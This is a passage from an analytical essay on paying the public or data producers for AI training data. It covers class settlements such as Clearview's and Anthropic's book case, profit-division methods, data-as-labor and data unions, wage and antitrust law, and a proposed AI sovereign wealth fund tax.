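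None of the eight original class representatives accepted this settlement. According to the lead lawyers, some of the representatives' attorneys wanted only an injunction, which is an order to stop, and others would have continued the case even if it bankrupted Clearview. The lead lawyers found four new representatives who agreed to the settlement. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia objected, but the district court approved it in March 2025. Two members of the nationwide class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed, and a bipartisan group of states supported them. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states wanted an injunction, or at least a way for anyone in the country to opt out of the database.

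### Why the judges accepted equity but not the settlement

On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval, but Judge Hamilton, writing for all three judges, saw no inherent problem with paying the class through a stake in the company. The objectors said the class might get nothing. Hamilton replied that the alternative was a serious risk of bankruptcy, not a guaranteed payment. He added that the stake could gain value, while legal costs can only reduce a fixed fund, and that the lawyers would be paid only when the class was. After allowing for the companies' different resources, he found $52 million in line with other settlements over face data, which ranged from $35 million for Snap to $650 million for Facebook.

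The objectors' moral argument, that the settlement would give victims a financial interest in the invasion of privacy they had sued to stop, is harder to dismiss. They drew on *Injury Equity* (Schaack 2025), a law review comment on settlements of this kind. Hamilton called these attacks thoughtful but said their weight depended on how strong the privacy claims were. The objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated, and according to the American Civil Liberties Union, its earlier settlement with the company had already barred Clearview from selling access to most private businesses. Whether the business should exist was a question for legislators. Hamilton was also intrigued by Schaack's suggestion that class members could sell their shares to one another, so that those who wanted nothing to do with the company could take cash immediately.

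The settlement failed because people entitled to only one share had no representative or lawyer of their own. Every representative who approved it lived in a state whose residents got extra shares, and each dollar that went to Illinois residents came out of someone else's payment. Hamilton accepted that the Illinois claims were stronger and that equal shares would have been unfair to people there. But the court could not tell whether a ten-to-one ratio was fair when nobody had argued for the people getting one share. The judges also told the district court to look into why all eight original representatives had been replaced, and to find out what the revenue option was worth before approving anything similar.

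Much of the opinion would hurt a national claim over AI training. Hamilton described the unjust enrichment claim as speculative, partly because Clearview took pictures that were already public, without hacking or deceiving anyone. Unjust enrichment law also varies so much from state to state that a judge could hardly try everyone's claims together. Such a nationwide class can settle, but it has little leverage without a credible threat of trial.

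Writers have already had the same conflict over shares. Hamilton relied on a 2011 decision about freelance journalists whose articles publishers had put into databases without permission. The proposed settlement would have paid less for articles not registered with the Copyright Office, and an appeals court rejected it because nobody represented only the writers of those articles. Almost all forum posts and blogs are unregistered, so most people who wrote training text would be in the group with weaker claims.

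The case is back in the district court, according to Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented the objectors. No new settlement had become public by early December 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview is contesting a fine from Britain's privacy regulator in a separate case, and has argued that an order to delete data could end its business. If that is right, the value of any stake in the company depends partly on regulators losing such cases.

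When a class has too many members to pay, the money may go to others. In August 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel approved a $62 million settlement over Google's collection of location data that pays lawyers and outside organizations but gives users nothing. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* reports that the majority agreed that paying everyone would be infeasible. The settlement resembles a small public fund, except that the parties choose the recipients with a judge's approval and voters have no say.

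### Measuring a share of the profits

The size of an award depends on whether a court bases it on the company's profits, a reasonable royalty, a fixed sum for each work or a share of the company. Profits seem the obvious measure if the complaint is that AI companies got rich from other people's writing, but it is hard to determine how much of the profit came from that writing.

The developer in the opening example had sales of $100 million and costs of $70 million, for an accounting profit of $30 million. Suppose it spent $50 million on computing, $18 million on research staff and $2 million on collecting and cleaning text, and that a court has found its use of the writers' text wrongful. Without that text, it could have trained on old books and government documents and made $18 million. Without its own researchers, it could have followed published methods and made $6 million. Without enough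 computing, it would have made nothing. None of these inputs would have earned anything on its own.

| Way of dividing the $30 million | Writers' text | Computing | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to cost | $0.9 million | $21.4 million | $7.7 million |
| Profit lost if the input is missing | $12 million | $30 million | $24 million |
| Average contribution | $5 million | $14 million | $11 million |

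Dividing the profit in proportion to each input's cost gives the text almost nothing, but that is circular, since the text cost little only because nobody paid the writers. Measuring what the company would lose without each input gives the text $12 million. The amounts for the three inputs add up to $66 million, more than twice the profit, because each input gets credit for what the inputs produced together.

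The third method, which economists call the Shapley value, avoids this. It adds the inputs one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and credits each input with the average profit it adds. The text adds nothing if it comes first, or if it comes second after the staff. It adds $6 million if it comes second after the computing, and $12 million in the two orders in which it comes last, so its average is $5 million. But that figure depends entirely on the guesses about $18 million and $6 million, which a real developer would dispute and which only its own experiments could test.

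Even $5 million includes some of the normal return to investors. Only a third of this developer's profit is rent, so a claim limited to AI rents would yield about $1.7 million. Courts that order disgorgement usually start from accounting profit and don't separate rent from the normal return.

Judges in copyright cases have mostly settled for rough estimates of how much profit came from the copied work. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), a film had copied parts of a play and earned more than $580,000. The stars, the director and the studio's name had drawn most of the audience, and experts put the play's contribution at 12 percent at most. The appeals court awarded 20 percent so that any error would favor the playwrights, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award. American copyright law also helps claimants by requiring them to prove only the infringer's revenue, while the infringer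 has to prove its costs and how much of the profit came from other sources.

### Anthropic's accounts and a royalty

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, so a share of that quarter's operating profit would be worth nothing, however much the text had contributed. A royalty of 1 percent of revenue would come to $170 million.

The loss depends on which costs count. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports from the company's filing that computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, or 58 percent of revenue. The costs also included about $2 billion for a program that matches donations, which involved no cash payment. A judge might refuse to deduct that expense, since Anthropic did not need the program to sell Claude. The loss would then become a profit of about $1.4 billion, and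 the text's average share in the example, a sixth, would be about $240 million. That one decision could raise the award from nothing to more than the royalty. Over the first nine months of the year, the company reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion and an adjusted profit of $4.1 billion, which leaves out items such as stock pay, donated shares and legal settlements.

A royalty avoids these arguments because, like rent on a shop, it is owed even in a bad year. Courts usually set one by asking what a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed on before the use began. The royalty for a single forum post would be close to zero. It might be substantial for all forum posts together, but no one could have sold them all, so a judge would be inventing a negotiation that could not have happened. Existing deals such as HarperCollins's are mostly flat fees, so they give little evidence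 of what percentage a court should set.

The sums also look smaller when divided among everyone. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so a 1 percent royalty would raise $680 million, or about $2 for each American. Like any charge on sales, the royalty would also fall on companies that earn no rent.

### A fixed sum for each work

A fixed sum doesn't depend on profits or on how much a work contributed. American copyright law lets owners who registered in time choose damages set by statute instead of proving a loss. These are normally between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The threat of such damages led to the settlement between Anthropic and book authors, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*,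 2026).

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over 482,460 books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, or about $3,000 per book. The total would have been about $362 million at the statutory minimum of $750 per book, and about $72 billion at the maximum for willful infringement. The law firm Pearl Cohen notes that the court saw a possible constitutional problem with a verdict of several billion dollars. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, and the settlement covers only conduct up to August 25, 2025.

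The payment was unusually easy to distribute because books have titles, publishers and registration numbers. By April 2026 people had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that, after $101.6 million in lawyers' fees and other costs, about $3,127 remains for each claimed book. The amount is the same regardless of a book's sales, and authors generally have to split it with their publishers.

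The class included only books registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication and either before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, many of them duplicates. People whose books were left out objected, but the judge overruled them because people outside a class can't object to its settlement. They kept their own claims, but without registration they can't demand the statutory sums. Leaving them out avoided the kind of conflict that undid the Clearview settlement.

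This is the largest payment so far over AI training material, but extending the method to everyone would produce absurd sums. A billion forum posts at $750 each would be $750 billion, about 44 times Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. A legislature could set a much lower sum per post, but then finding the writer would often cost more than the payment.

### Taking a share of the company

Equity suits a company that is valuable but has little cash or profit. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, 1 percent of the company was worth about $17.5 billion, more than a 1 percent royalty would bring in over 25 years at the third-quarter rate. A stake would capture normal returns as well as AI rents if investors have guessed right, but very little if they have guessed wrong.

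A stake would also give its holders a reason to want the company to grow. Some writers would welcome that, but someone whose complaint is that a chatbot took their job might feel like one of Schaack's victims turned shareholders. Equity has also depended on consent so far. Clearview offered the 23 percent because both sides feared bankruptcy, whereas an AI developer with a trillion-dollar valuation can pay any likely judgment in cash. To get shares from Anthropic or OpenAI in a settlement, a public claimant would therefore need a much stronger case than the class had against Clearview. Otherwise, a legislature would have to require the companies to provide them.

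## Data as labor

Advocates of data as labor want companies to pay people who produce data the way they pay workers, whether or not anyone broke a law. Most of the money that AI companies have paid over training data has instead settled claims of wrongdoing, such as copying books from pirate sites.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier set out an early version of the data-as-labor argument in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). Translation programs learned from sentences that people had translated, then took over some of the translators' work. Lanier thought the translators should receive a small payment whenever a program used what it had learned from them. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues turned this into an economic argument in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). The group included Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, who developed the proposal further with the law professor Eric Posner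 in *Radical Markets* (2018).

Companies currently treat data as capital. A platform gathers data by watching what people do, owns it, and gives them free email or search in return. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl compare data treated this way to free land that companies discover and take. If data were labor, the platform would be using something its users had made, and it would owe them wages. Lanier and Weyl hope that those wages would give people income and a sense of purpose if AI takes over many ordinary jobs.

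The evidence is uneven for the proposal's four premises: producing data takes effort, a few big buyers hold down its price, free data is worse than it could be, and payment would correct both problems.

### How a single buyer holds down a wage

A monopsony is a market in which one or a few buyers can hold down the price they pay. In a hypothetical market for answers to medical questions, the first answer a company buys each day is worth $12 to it. Every extra answer teaches the company a little less, so the value of one more falls by $1 with each thousand it buys. The company also has to pay more to attract more writers. It can get 1,000 answers a day at $1 each, 2,000 at $2 each, and so on. If many companies compete for answers, they bid the price up to $6. At that price, writers supply 6,000 answers a day, and the last one is worth $6 to its buyer.

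A company with no rivals stops earlier. At $4 each, it gets 4,000 answers for $16,000. To get another thousand, it would have to pay everyone $5. That would add $9,000 to its bill, but the extra answers are worth only about $7,500, so it stays at 4,000. The writers earn $4 for answers worth at least $8 to the company, and people who would gladly have written another 2,000 don't. The company's profit is $24,000 a day, compared with $18,000 if it had to compete.

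A legal minimum of $6 would undo the harm, because the company could no longer save money by buying less. Lanier and Weyl suggest considering a "minimum data wage" for this reason. Regulators would have to get the number about right, though, because at a minimum of $8 the company would go back to buying 4,000 answers.

Posner and Weyl argue that the big platforms' buying power may be holding the data wage at zero, or more precisely at the value of the services that users get for free. But a price of zero doesn't prove monopsony. If people liked giving advice enough to write 12,000 answers a day for nothing, the price would be zero even with a hundred companies bidding, because at that volume one more answer would be worth nothing to any of them.

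In the graph, a monopsonist also buys too little. AI developers have instead copied nearly all the public data they could reach. This required no new writing, and a developer that copies text without paying has no reason to copy less.

Monopsony better describes the market for data that people produce to order. Lanier and Weyl mention research by the economists Arindrajit Dube, Jeff Jacobs, Suresh Naidu and Siddharth Suri on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where companies pay people small sums for tasks such as labeling images. The economists estimated that an employer who cut pay by a tenth would lose only about 1 percent of its workers, which gives employers a lot of room to underpay. Buyers of existing data collections are also somewhat concentrated. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly reported data deals,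 and OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them.

### Whether producing data is work

*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defines data labor as any activity that produces digital records useful for generating capital. This includes labeling images for pay, posting on a social network, leaving a trail of clicks, and even sleeping while a phone collects data, whether or not the person knows that a company is recording it.

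Counting all data production as labor makes the term much broader than what most people mean by work. A person who spends an hour explaining insulin doses on a forum has made an effort, but so has someone who cooks dinner for friends, and neither expects a wage. Typing a search query takes a few seconds, and people do it to find something out. If effort is the reason to pay people, it supports paying the forum writer a little, the searcher almost nothing, and a passenger who generates data while asleep nothing.

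A better defense of the proposal rests on bargaining power rather than effort. Labor law exists largely because an employer can usually do without any one worker more easily than the worker can do without the job. Internet users are in a similar position, because a platform loses little when one person leaves. It can therefore write terms that favor itself, often including the right to reuse data for purposes nobody has thought of yet. If weak bargaining power justifies unions and minimum wages for factory workers, it may justify similar protections for people who supply data.

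This defense is partly persuasive, but workers aren't the only people with weak bargaining power. Small farmers also sell to a few large buyers, and in 1922 Congress let them market their crops through cooperatives without classifying them as employees. So the comparison with labor supports some form of collective bargaining more clearly than a wage.

Li and colleagues classify data labor partly by whether someone else could easily supply the same data and whether the resulting technology affects the person's livelihood. These two features help identify the strongest cases. An illustrator with an unusual style, whose pictures train a program that then competes for the same commissions, has a strong case on both counts.

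### Why one person's data is cheap

Even if no buyer had any power over the price, one person's data would be cheap because other people's data reveals much of the same information. *Data Trading with a Monopoly Social Network* (2020) gives an example with two users so alike that whatever is true of one is almost certainly true of the other. The platform would pay $1 for information about each of them. The first user values her privacy at 50 cents, so she is willing to sell. Suppose the second values hers at $3. She would otherwise refuse any offer the platform would make, but it has already learned nearly everything about her from the first user. She has little left to protect, so she sells for almost nothing. Her sale exposes the first user in the same way, so the first user can't charge much either. The platform gets information worth $2 to it for close to zero, and the users lose privacy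 they valued at $3.50.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, reach a similar result in a market with many consumers. A company that buys data has to compensate each person only for the harm that her own disclosure does to her, not for what her data reveals about others or what theirs reveals about her. As the number of people grows, each person's data adds less to the total, and the gap widens between what the data is worth and what the company pays for it.

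Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, find that competition between platforms does not correct the low price of data and can leave people worse off. This is a serious problem for the monopsony premise, because breaking up the biggest buyers could leave that price about where it is. It is less of a problem for data unions, since one organization selling many users' data could stop them from undercutting one another.

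These models concern personal data, where the seller gives up some privacy. Text on the open web is different because its writers wanted strangers to read it. But their contributions overlap at least as much. Thousands of people have explained online how insulin works, and losing any one explanation would make little difference to a developer.

### What one book is worth

Meta relied on this overlap in its defense when thirteen authors sued it for using their books to train its Llama models. One of its expert witnesses said a single book changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06 percent, a change no different from noise. The computer scientist Nicholas Vincent passes on a warning that such a figure depends on the model's size, the choice of tests and the random variation between training runs.

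Vincent's main objection is that Meta's expert measured the wrong unit. If a thousand forum answers all explain the same fact about insulin, a model trained without any one of them can still answer a question about it correctly, so each answer seems to be worth nothing. But the model gets the question wrong if all thousand are removed, so the group is worth as much as a correct answer, even though the individual values add up to zero. Vincent argues that no technical method can settle which group to measure, because that depends on which people can organize and bargain together, and suggests measuring whole economic sectors or groups of firms as a compromise between a single book and all the writers in the world.

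Meta's behavior suggests that its expert's figure is a poor measure of the value of books as a group. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), one Meta employee called books the best resources the team could think of, and the head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses for them.

Paying individuals by contribution would still be difficult. The direct way to measure a text's contribution is to retrain the model without it, and developers can't do that for billions of texts. Researchers have approximations that take less computation. Those that take the least look for similar wording in the training text and the model's output, but Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, doubt that they are accurate enough to decide who gets paid.

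### What paying everyone would cost

Kandpal and Raffel avoid that problem by estimating what it would cost to hire people to write the training text from scratch. They assume that a person writes 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At that rate, about a fifth of a cent per word, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150, and the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560. The estimate is deliberately low. The publisher spent $32 million on the encyclopedia's fifteenth edition, not counting printing.

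They applied this rate to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Writing the training text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, including hardware, energy and, for some models, researchers' pay. For OpenAI's GPT-4 the ratio was about 300. For eight of ten organizations that train such models, the text would have cost more than a tenth of their yearly revenue, and for three of those it would have cost more than all of it.

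At the same rate, and if three words make about four tokens, the 15 trillion tokens of training text for Llama 3 would cost about $24 billion. A 300-token forum post would earn 48 cents. Meta expected between $2 billion and $3 billion of revenue from generative AI in 2025, which would not have covered that bill.

Kandpal and Raffel therefore suggest a royalty on a model's revenue, which would spread the payments over time and let contributors gain if the model did well. Meta forecast revenue from generative AI of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. A 1 percent royalty on that revenue would raise $4.6 billion to $14 billion, well short of the $24 billion.

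The calculation is a sound measure of how much writing went into these models but a poor guide to a fair wage. Employers pay wages to get work done, but people had already written this text, mostly for other readers. They wrote it once, and every developer can copy the same words. If ten developers each paid the full amount, the writers would receive ten times the cost of the work. If the developers split it, each would owe $2.4 billion, and that share would change whenever another developer entered the market.

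### Whether payment would improve the data

Lanier and Weyl expect wages to encourage people to produce more and better data. Some evidence supports this. Google Answers, which closed in 2006, let people offer up to $200 for an answer from a Google-approved researcher. Maxwell Harper and colleagues found in 2008 that its answers were usually better than those on free sites, and that higher fees bought better answers. They also found that Yahoo Answers, a free site where anyone could reply, did better than free library services that relied on particular experts.

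Small payments can reduce contributions, however. In an experiment published by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in 2000, Israeli high-school students collected money for charity door to door. Students who received 1 percent of what they raised collected less than unpaid students, and even those who received 10 percent collected slightly less than the unpaid group. A forum that started to pay 20 or 48 cents per answer might lose some of its most generous contributors.

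AI companies already pay for data when they need something better than the open web. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, report that Mercor, a firm that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to write material for AI developers, had annualized revenue of $450 million. This supports the premise that payment improves quality. It also suggests that companies will pay for quality without new rights, at least when they can specify what they want and check what they get.

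Paying for training data could also lead customers to replace some creators' work with AI. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a website like Shutterstock, which sells photographs and lets customers generate pictures with an AI trained on them. There are two photographers, one better than the other. If the site doesn't pay for training data, it has to make sure the weaker photographer still sells some pictures, because a photographer who earns nothing will leave and take the pictures away, which makes the AI worse. If the site has to share its AI income with both photographers, the weaker one will stay even without selling a single picture. The site then raises the price of photographs, and the weaker photographer's customers turn to the AI.

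The AI is equally good and costs the same in both cases. In the model, the payment makes both photographers better off, while the site earns less and customers get a worse deal. Whether that counts as success depends on why people want data to be treated as labor. The weaker photographer has more money but no longer sells to anyone, which is disappointing if the aim was to give people meaningful work.

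The conclusion assumes that photographers can withdraw their pictures from the AI. Someone whose blog is already in a training collection can't withdraw it, so the developer has no reason to protect the blogger's audience even when training is unpaid. Paying the blogger therefore would not weaken any existing protection.

### Data unions

A single contributor has almost no bargaining power, so the proposal relies on organizations to bargain for large groups. Posner and Weyl describe a data labor union that would recruit members by promising them better pay, check the quality of their data, help them develop skills, and negotiate with companies such as Facebook and Google. If talks failed, it could call a strike. Members might stay away from Facebook for a day, or reach it through the union's own platform, which could block their accounts until the strike ended.

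Posner and Weyl think a strike by users who supply data could be more powerful than one in a factory, because the strikers are also the customers. Facebook would lose data and advertising income at the same time, as if car workers could refuse both to build cars and to buy them.

Volunteers have already tried something close to this. In June 2023, the unpaid moderators of thousands of Reddit forums closed them to protest Reddit's plan to charge outside apps for access to its data. Reddit exempted apps that help disabled users but kept the fees and warned moderators that it could replace them. Most forums reopened within weeks. In 2024, after Stack Overflow agreed to let OpenAI use its posts, some users tried to delete or rewrite their answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts.

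The Stack Overflow protest shows the main weakness of a data strike. Unlike a factory whose workers have left, a developer can keep operating with the text it has already copied. The European right to have personal data deleted does not cover most ordinary writing, and even when a company deletes data, it is hard to tell whether it has removed the data's effect on its models. A union's leverage therefore comes mainly from new material, such as next year's news reports, unpublished recordings, or professionals' corrections to an AI's work.

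A union would also need to know what data a company had used. According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), creators' current protests are fundamentally about companies not disclosing this, because people can't exercise their rights over copying they don't know about.

Existing unions have done better than new ones. *Le Monde*'s journalists won a 25 percent share of the newspaper's income from AI licenses through their union. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this a notable exception. In 17 of the 24 major deals they examined, the money went only to intermediaries such as publishers and platforms. Jia and colleagues found that only 6 of the 73 deals they studied mentioned any share for contributors, and that Reddit had data licenses worth $203 million by early 2024 but paid nothing to the people who wrote the posts. Forum users have no employer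 used to bargaining with them, as *Le Monde*'s journalists did. Data unions, including one started in the Netherlands in 2018, remain small.

### Whether contributors are workers under present law

The federal Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay a minimum wage. Its definition of "employ" is unusually broad and includes "to suffer or permit to work." Taken literally, that could cover Facebook, because it permits its users to post.

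Courts decide who is an employee by looking at the economic reality of the relationship. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court held that people who spent about a week learning to be railroad brakemen were not employees, because they trained for their own benefit and the railroad had not promised to pay them. In 1985 it held that members of a religious foundation who worked in its gas stations and other businesses were employees because they expected food, clothing and shelter in return, even though they insisted they were volunteers. An expectation of some return matters a great deal, so the Huffington Post's unpaid bloggers would probably have lost under wage law too.

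AOL's volunteers came closer to establishing that they were employees. In the 1990s, thousands of "community leaders" ran chat rooms and message boards for AOL, then the largest American internet provider. They trained, worked set shifts and filed reports in exchange for free or discounted accounts. Two of them sued for the minimum wage in 1999. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the case in 2006, and AOL settled for $15 million in 2010. No court ruled on whether they were employees, but the shifts and supervision made their claim credible. Reddit's moderators are somewhat similar to these volunteers, but people who only post on Reddit are not.

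In 2016, a federal court in California dismissed a lawsuit over unpaid data labor. Google's reCAPTCHA test asked people to type two distorted words to prove they were human. Google knew only one of the words and used the answers to the other to help transcribe scanned books. A woman who had completed the test to open a Gmail account sued over the unpaid transcription under consumer law and for unjust enrichment. The judge saw no real loss in the few seconds it took to type a word.

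A wage claim against an AI developer would be weaker still, because the developer didn't ask for the posts, supervise the writers or even know who they were. Much of the text is also too old to support a claim, since workers generally have two years to sue for unpaid wages, or three if the employer broke the law willfully. If a claim succeeded, though, one hour at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 would pay the forum writer about 36 times the 20 cents that an even division of $10 billion in rent would yield.

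Existing wage law is more useful to people whom companies already pay for data. Since 2024, workers who label and write material for Scale AI, which supplies AI developers, have sued the company in California, claiming that it wrongly treated them as independent contractors and underpaid them.

### Antitrust obstacles to bargaining

Independent sellers who agree on a price usually break antitrust law. In the 1980s about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price fixing, however good the cause. A group of bloggers who refused to license their posts below a set price would run the same risk.

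Unions are exempt from antitrust law. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity," and later law protects workers who strike for better pay. Whether the law treats data as labor could therefore decide whether the people who produce it may bargain together. The protection is clearest for employees, but in 2022 a federal appeals court extended it to independent contractors, a group of jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race, because their dispute was about pay for their labor.

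The courts have been stricter with people who sell things. In 1962 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order against self-employed peddlers in Los Angeles who had joined a union and fixed the prices at which they bought and sold restaurant grease. Someone who licenses a finished novel resembles the peddlers more than the jockeys, while an expert who writes new answers to a developer's questions is closer to the jockeys. Posner and Weyl remark that an internet provider that organized a data strike would have to set itself up as a labor union to avoid antitrust charges, but calling itself a union would not be enough to protect it.

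Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want regulators to state clearly that people who produce information may bargain collectively with AI companies. Competition drives prices toward the cost of making one more copy, which for information is almost zero, so competing producers will earn almost nothing unless something such as copyright, secrecy or an agreement among them limits the supply. Vincent et al. argue that AI makes this worse, because companies with a lot of capital can extract far more from information that everyone can see.

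Vincent and colleagues propose joint ventures, organized by industry or community, that would hold their members' data and negotiate over its use, including which uses to rule out. They admit in a footnote that such groups could become cartels. This risk deserves more discussion, since a news cartel that could make OpenAI pay could also make a small search company or a university pay.

They add that American states could help, because antitrust law does not apply to a state's own regulation of a market. The U.S. Supreme Court established this in 1943 when it upheld a California program that controlled the sale of raisins to keep prices up. To qualify, the state has to set the policy clearly and supervise it. In 2018, a federal appeals court refused to exempt a Seattle ordinance that would have let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively, because it met neither condition. A state that wanted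 to let writers bargain collectively would also have to avoid conflict with federal copyright law.

Copyrighted works have an older route. American songwriters have long pooled their rights in organizations such as ASCAP and BMI, which sell radio stations a single license for millions of songs. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court held that this kind of license was not automatically illegal, partly because a station could still make a deal with an individual songwriter. When Meta sought licenses to train AI on books, it found that publishers generally didn't hold the rights, that thousands of authors held them separately, and that no comparable organization could license them all together.

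### Who would be paid, and out of what

A data union's collection would be its members' common property, like Ostrom's fisheries, so the public would have no share in it. A writers' union would pay a prolific author a lot and pay nothing to a truck driver who has never posted online and loses work to a self-driving truck. People who think AI profits should go to everyone equally will find this unfair, while those who think people should be paid for what they contribute will find it fairer than a dividend. Huq's idea that users' common labor makes the data theirs is an attempt to satisfy both views, but wages depend on each person's own work.

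Bargaining could capture AI rents, but it isn't designed to. The developer in the earlier example makes $30 million, including $10 million of rent, and would make $18 million without the writers' text. If all the writers belonged to one union that could withdraw the text, they could demand up to $12 million, because the company would rather pay than go without it. That is $2 million more than the rent. At that price, the company would keep running its existing model, but its investors would earn too little to fund the next one. If the two sides split the $12 million evenly, the writers would get $6 million and the company would keep $4 million of rent.

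If competition has already eliminated AI developers' rents, the public will cover most of the payment to writers through higher subscription prices. Writers can't capture chip makers' rents, because they have nothing to withhold that chip makers need.

The proposal best fits the novelist's next book, since copyright already covers the pirated one. A collective license could get the novelist and thousands of others a price for new works that none could negotiate alone.

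The diabetes answer is already in the training collections, and its writer can't withdraw it or claim back pay. The writer might earn something in the future, perhaps by joining a patients' group that sells access to members' new questions and answers, or by working for a company like Mercor if they have medical training. But that income would come from a license or ordinary paid work, and wouldn't compensate the writer for having helped build the models that exist today.

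Data as labor gives the public no claim to payment for the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, because its contributors have been dead for decades and a wage could not lead them to write more.

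## Taxes, levies and public funds created by statute

A legislature can tax a company without showing that the company used anyone's property. In 1937 the U.S. Supreme Court let Alabama tax employers to support the unemployed, although the employers said they had not caused the unemployment. The Court reasoned that a tax spreads the cost of government and doesn't have to match any benefit to the taxpayer. Congress could therefore tax an AI developer whether or not it trained on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which belongs to no one.

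### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders introduced his Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. It opens with findings that give the reasons for the law. One describes AI as "a public resource that derives its economic value from humanity's collective intelligence." Another states that a few oligarchs have essentially stolen the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. The rest of the bill doesn't depend on either finding. A company would owe the bill's tax because of its business and sales, and nobody would have to prove that it had copied anything.

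The tax is an excise, a tax on an activity, and companies would pay it in shares. Each company would issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50 percent of the total. A company with a million shares would issue another million to the Treasury, so someone who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent. A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it would apply again whenever the company issued more shares, including to its staff. Suppose the company later raised $100 million by selling shares to new investors. It would be worth $100 million more, and the Treasury, which would keep its half without paying, would gain $50 million at the expense of the existing private owners. Companies subject to the tax would probably borrow instead.

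The tax would take half the stock of any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, while a company just below that threshold would owe nothing. The bill's definition of AI includes large data centers, the chips and networking equipment inside them, advanced robots, and models that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) counts this breadth among the bill's practical problems. It is also the bill's main advantage over a lawsuit, because a tax can reach rents in chips and cloud computing that a claim based on copying can't. But the finding about stolen creative work doesn't explain why a robot maker should owe half its stock.

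A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Google, for example, would have to split its Gemini models from search and advertising. That would settle how much of Google's income comes from AI, but 90 days is a very short time to do it.

Taking shares also captures more than economic rent. The developer in the opening example earned $30 million on an investment of $200 million. If the Treasury owned half of the stock, the private investors would earn $15 million, or 7.5 percent, when they could have earned 10 percent elsewhere. Investors who have already spent their money would keep the company running. The bigger danger is to companies that have not yet reached $200 million in sales, because their investors would know in advance that the Treasury would receive half of the stock.

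### Where the yearly payment would come from

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates the stake's value at $7 trillion. A 5 percent annual payout would be $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 per American.

But the fund would hold shares, and AI companies rarely pay dividends. When a reporter asked what would happen if the companies never made a profit, Sanders said, "We will see what happens" (Munis, 2026, *Make AI work for ordinary people*). At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, half of the company was worth about $875 billion, so paying out 5 percent of that stake each year would take about $44 billion. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 and could not pay out close to that much.

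The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, expects that the government would have to sell shares to raise money until it had few left. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that two of Sanders's aims conflict, because the government would lose influence over the companies as it sold shares and spent the proceeds. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose work the bill draws on, reply in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that a 50 percent stake is large enough for the government to sell shares regularly without losing influence, and that it could also borrow against the stake.

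If the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 24 percent in fourteen years. That would still be enough to elect directors at most companies, but not to block decisions alone. The fund could keep its wealth much longer than its control, since its remaining shares would be worth more if the companies grew.

### Whether a resident could sue

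The bill wouldn't give anyone a right to $1,000. Each year, 5 percent of the fund's average value would be "authorized to be appropriated," so Congress would still have to pass a spending law before any money left the Treasury. Congress could spend it on direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment, in any proportion. Nothing in the bill lets a resident sue for a payment, and a court would have no amount to award. Wielechowski lost the suit over Alaska's dividend even though state law contained a formula for it.

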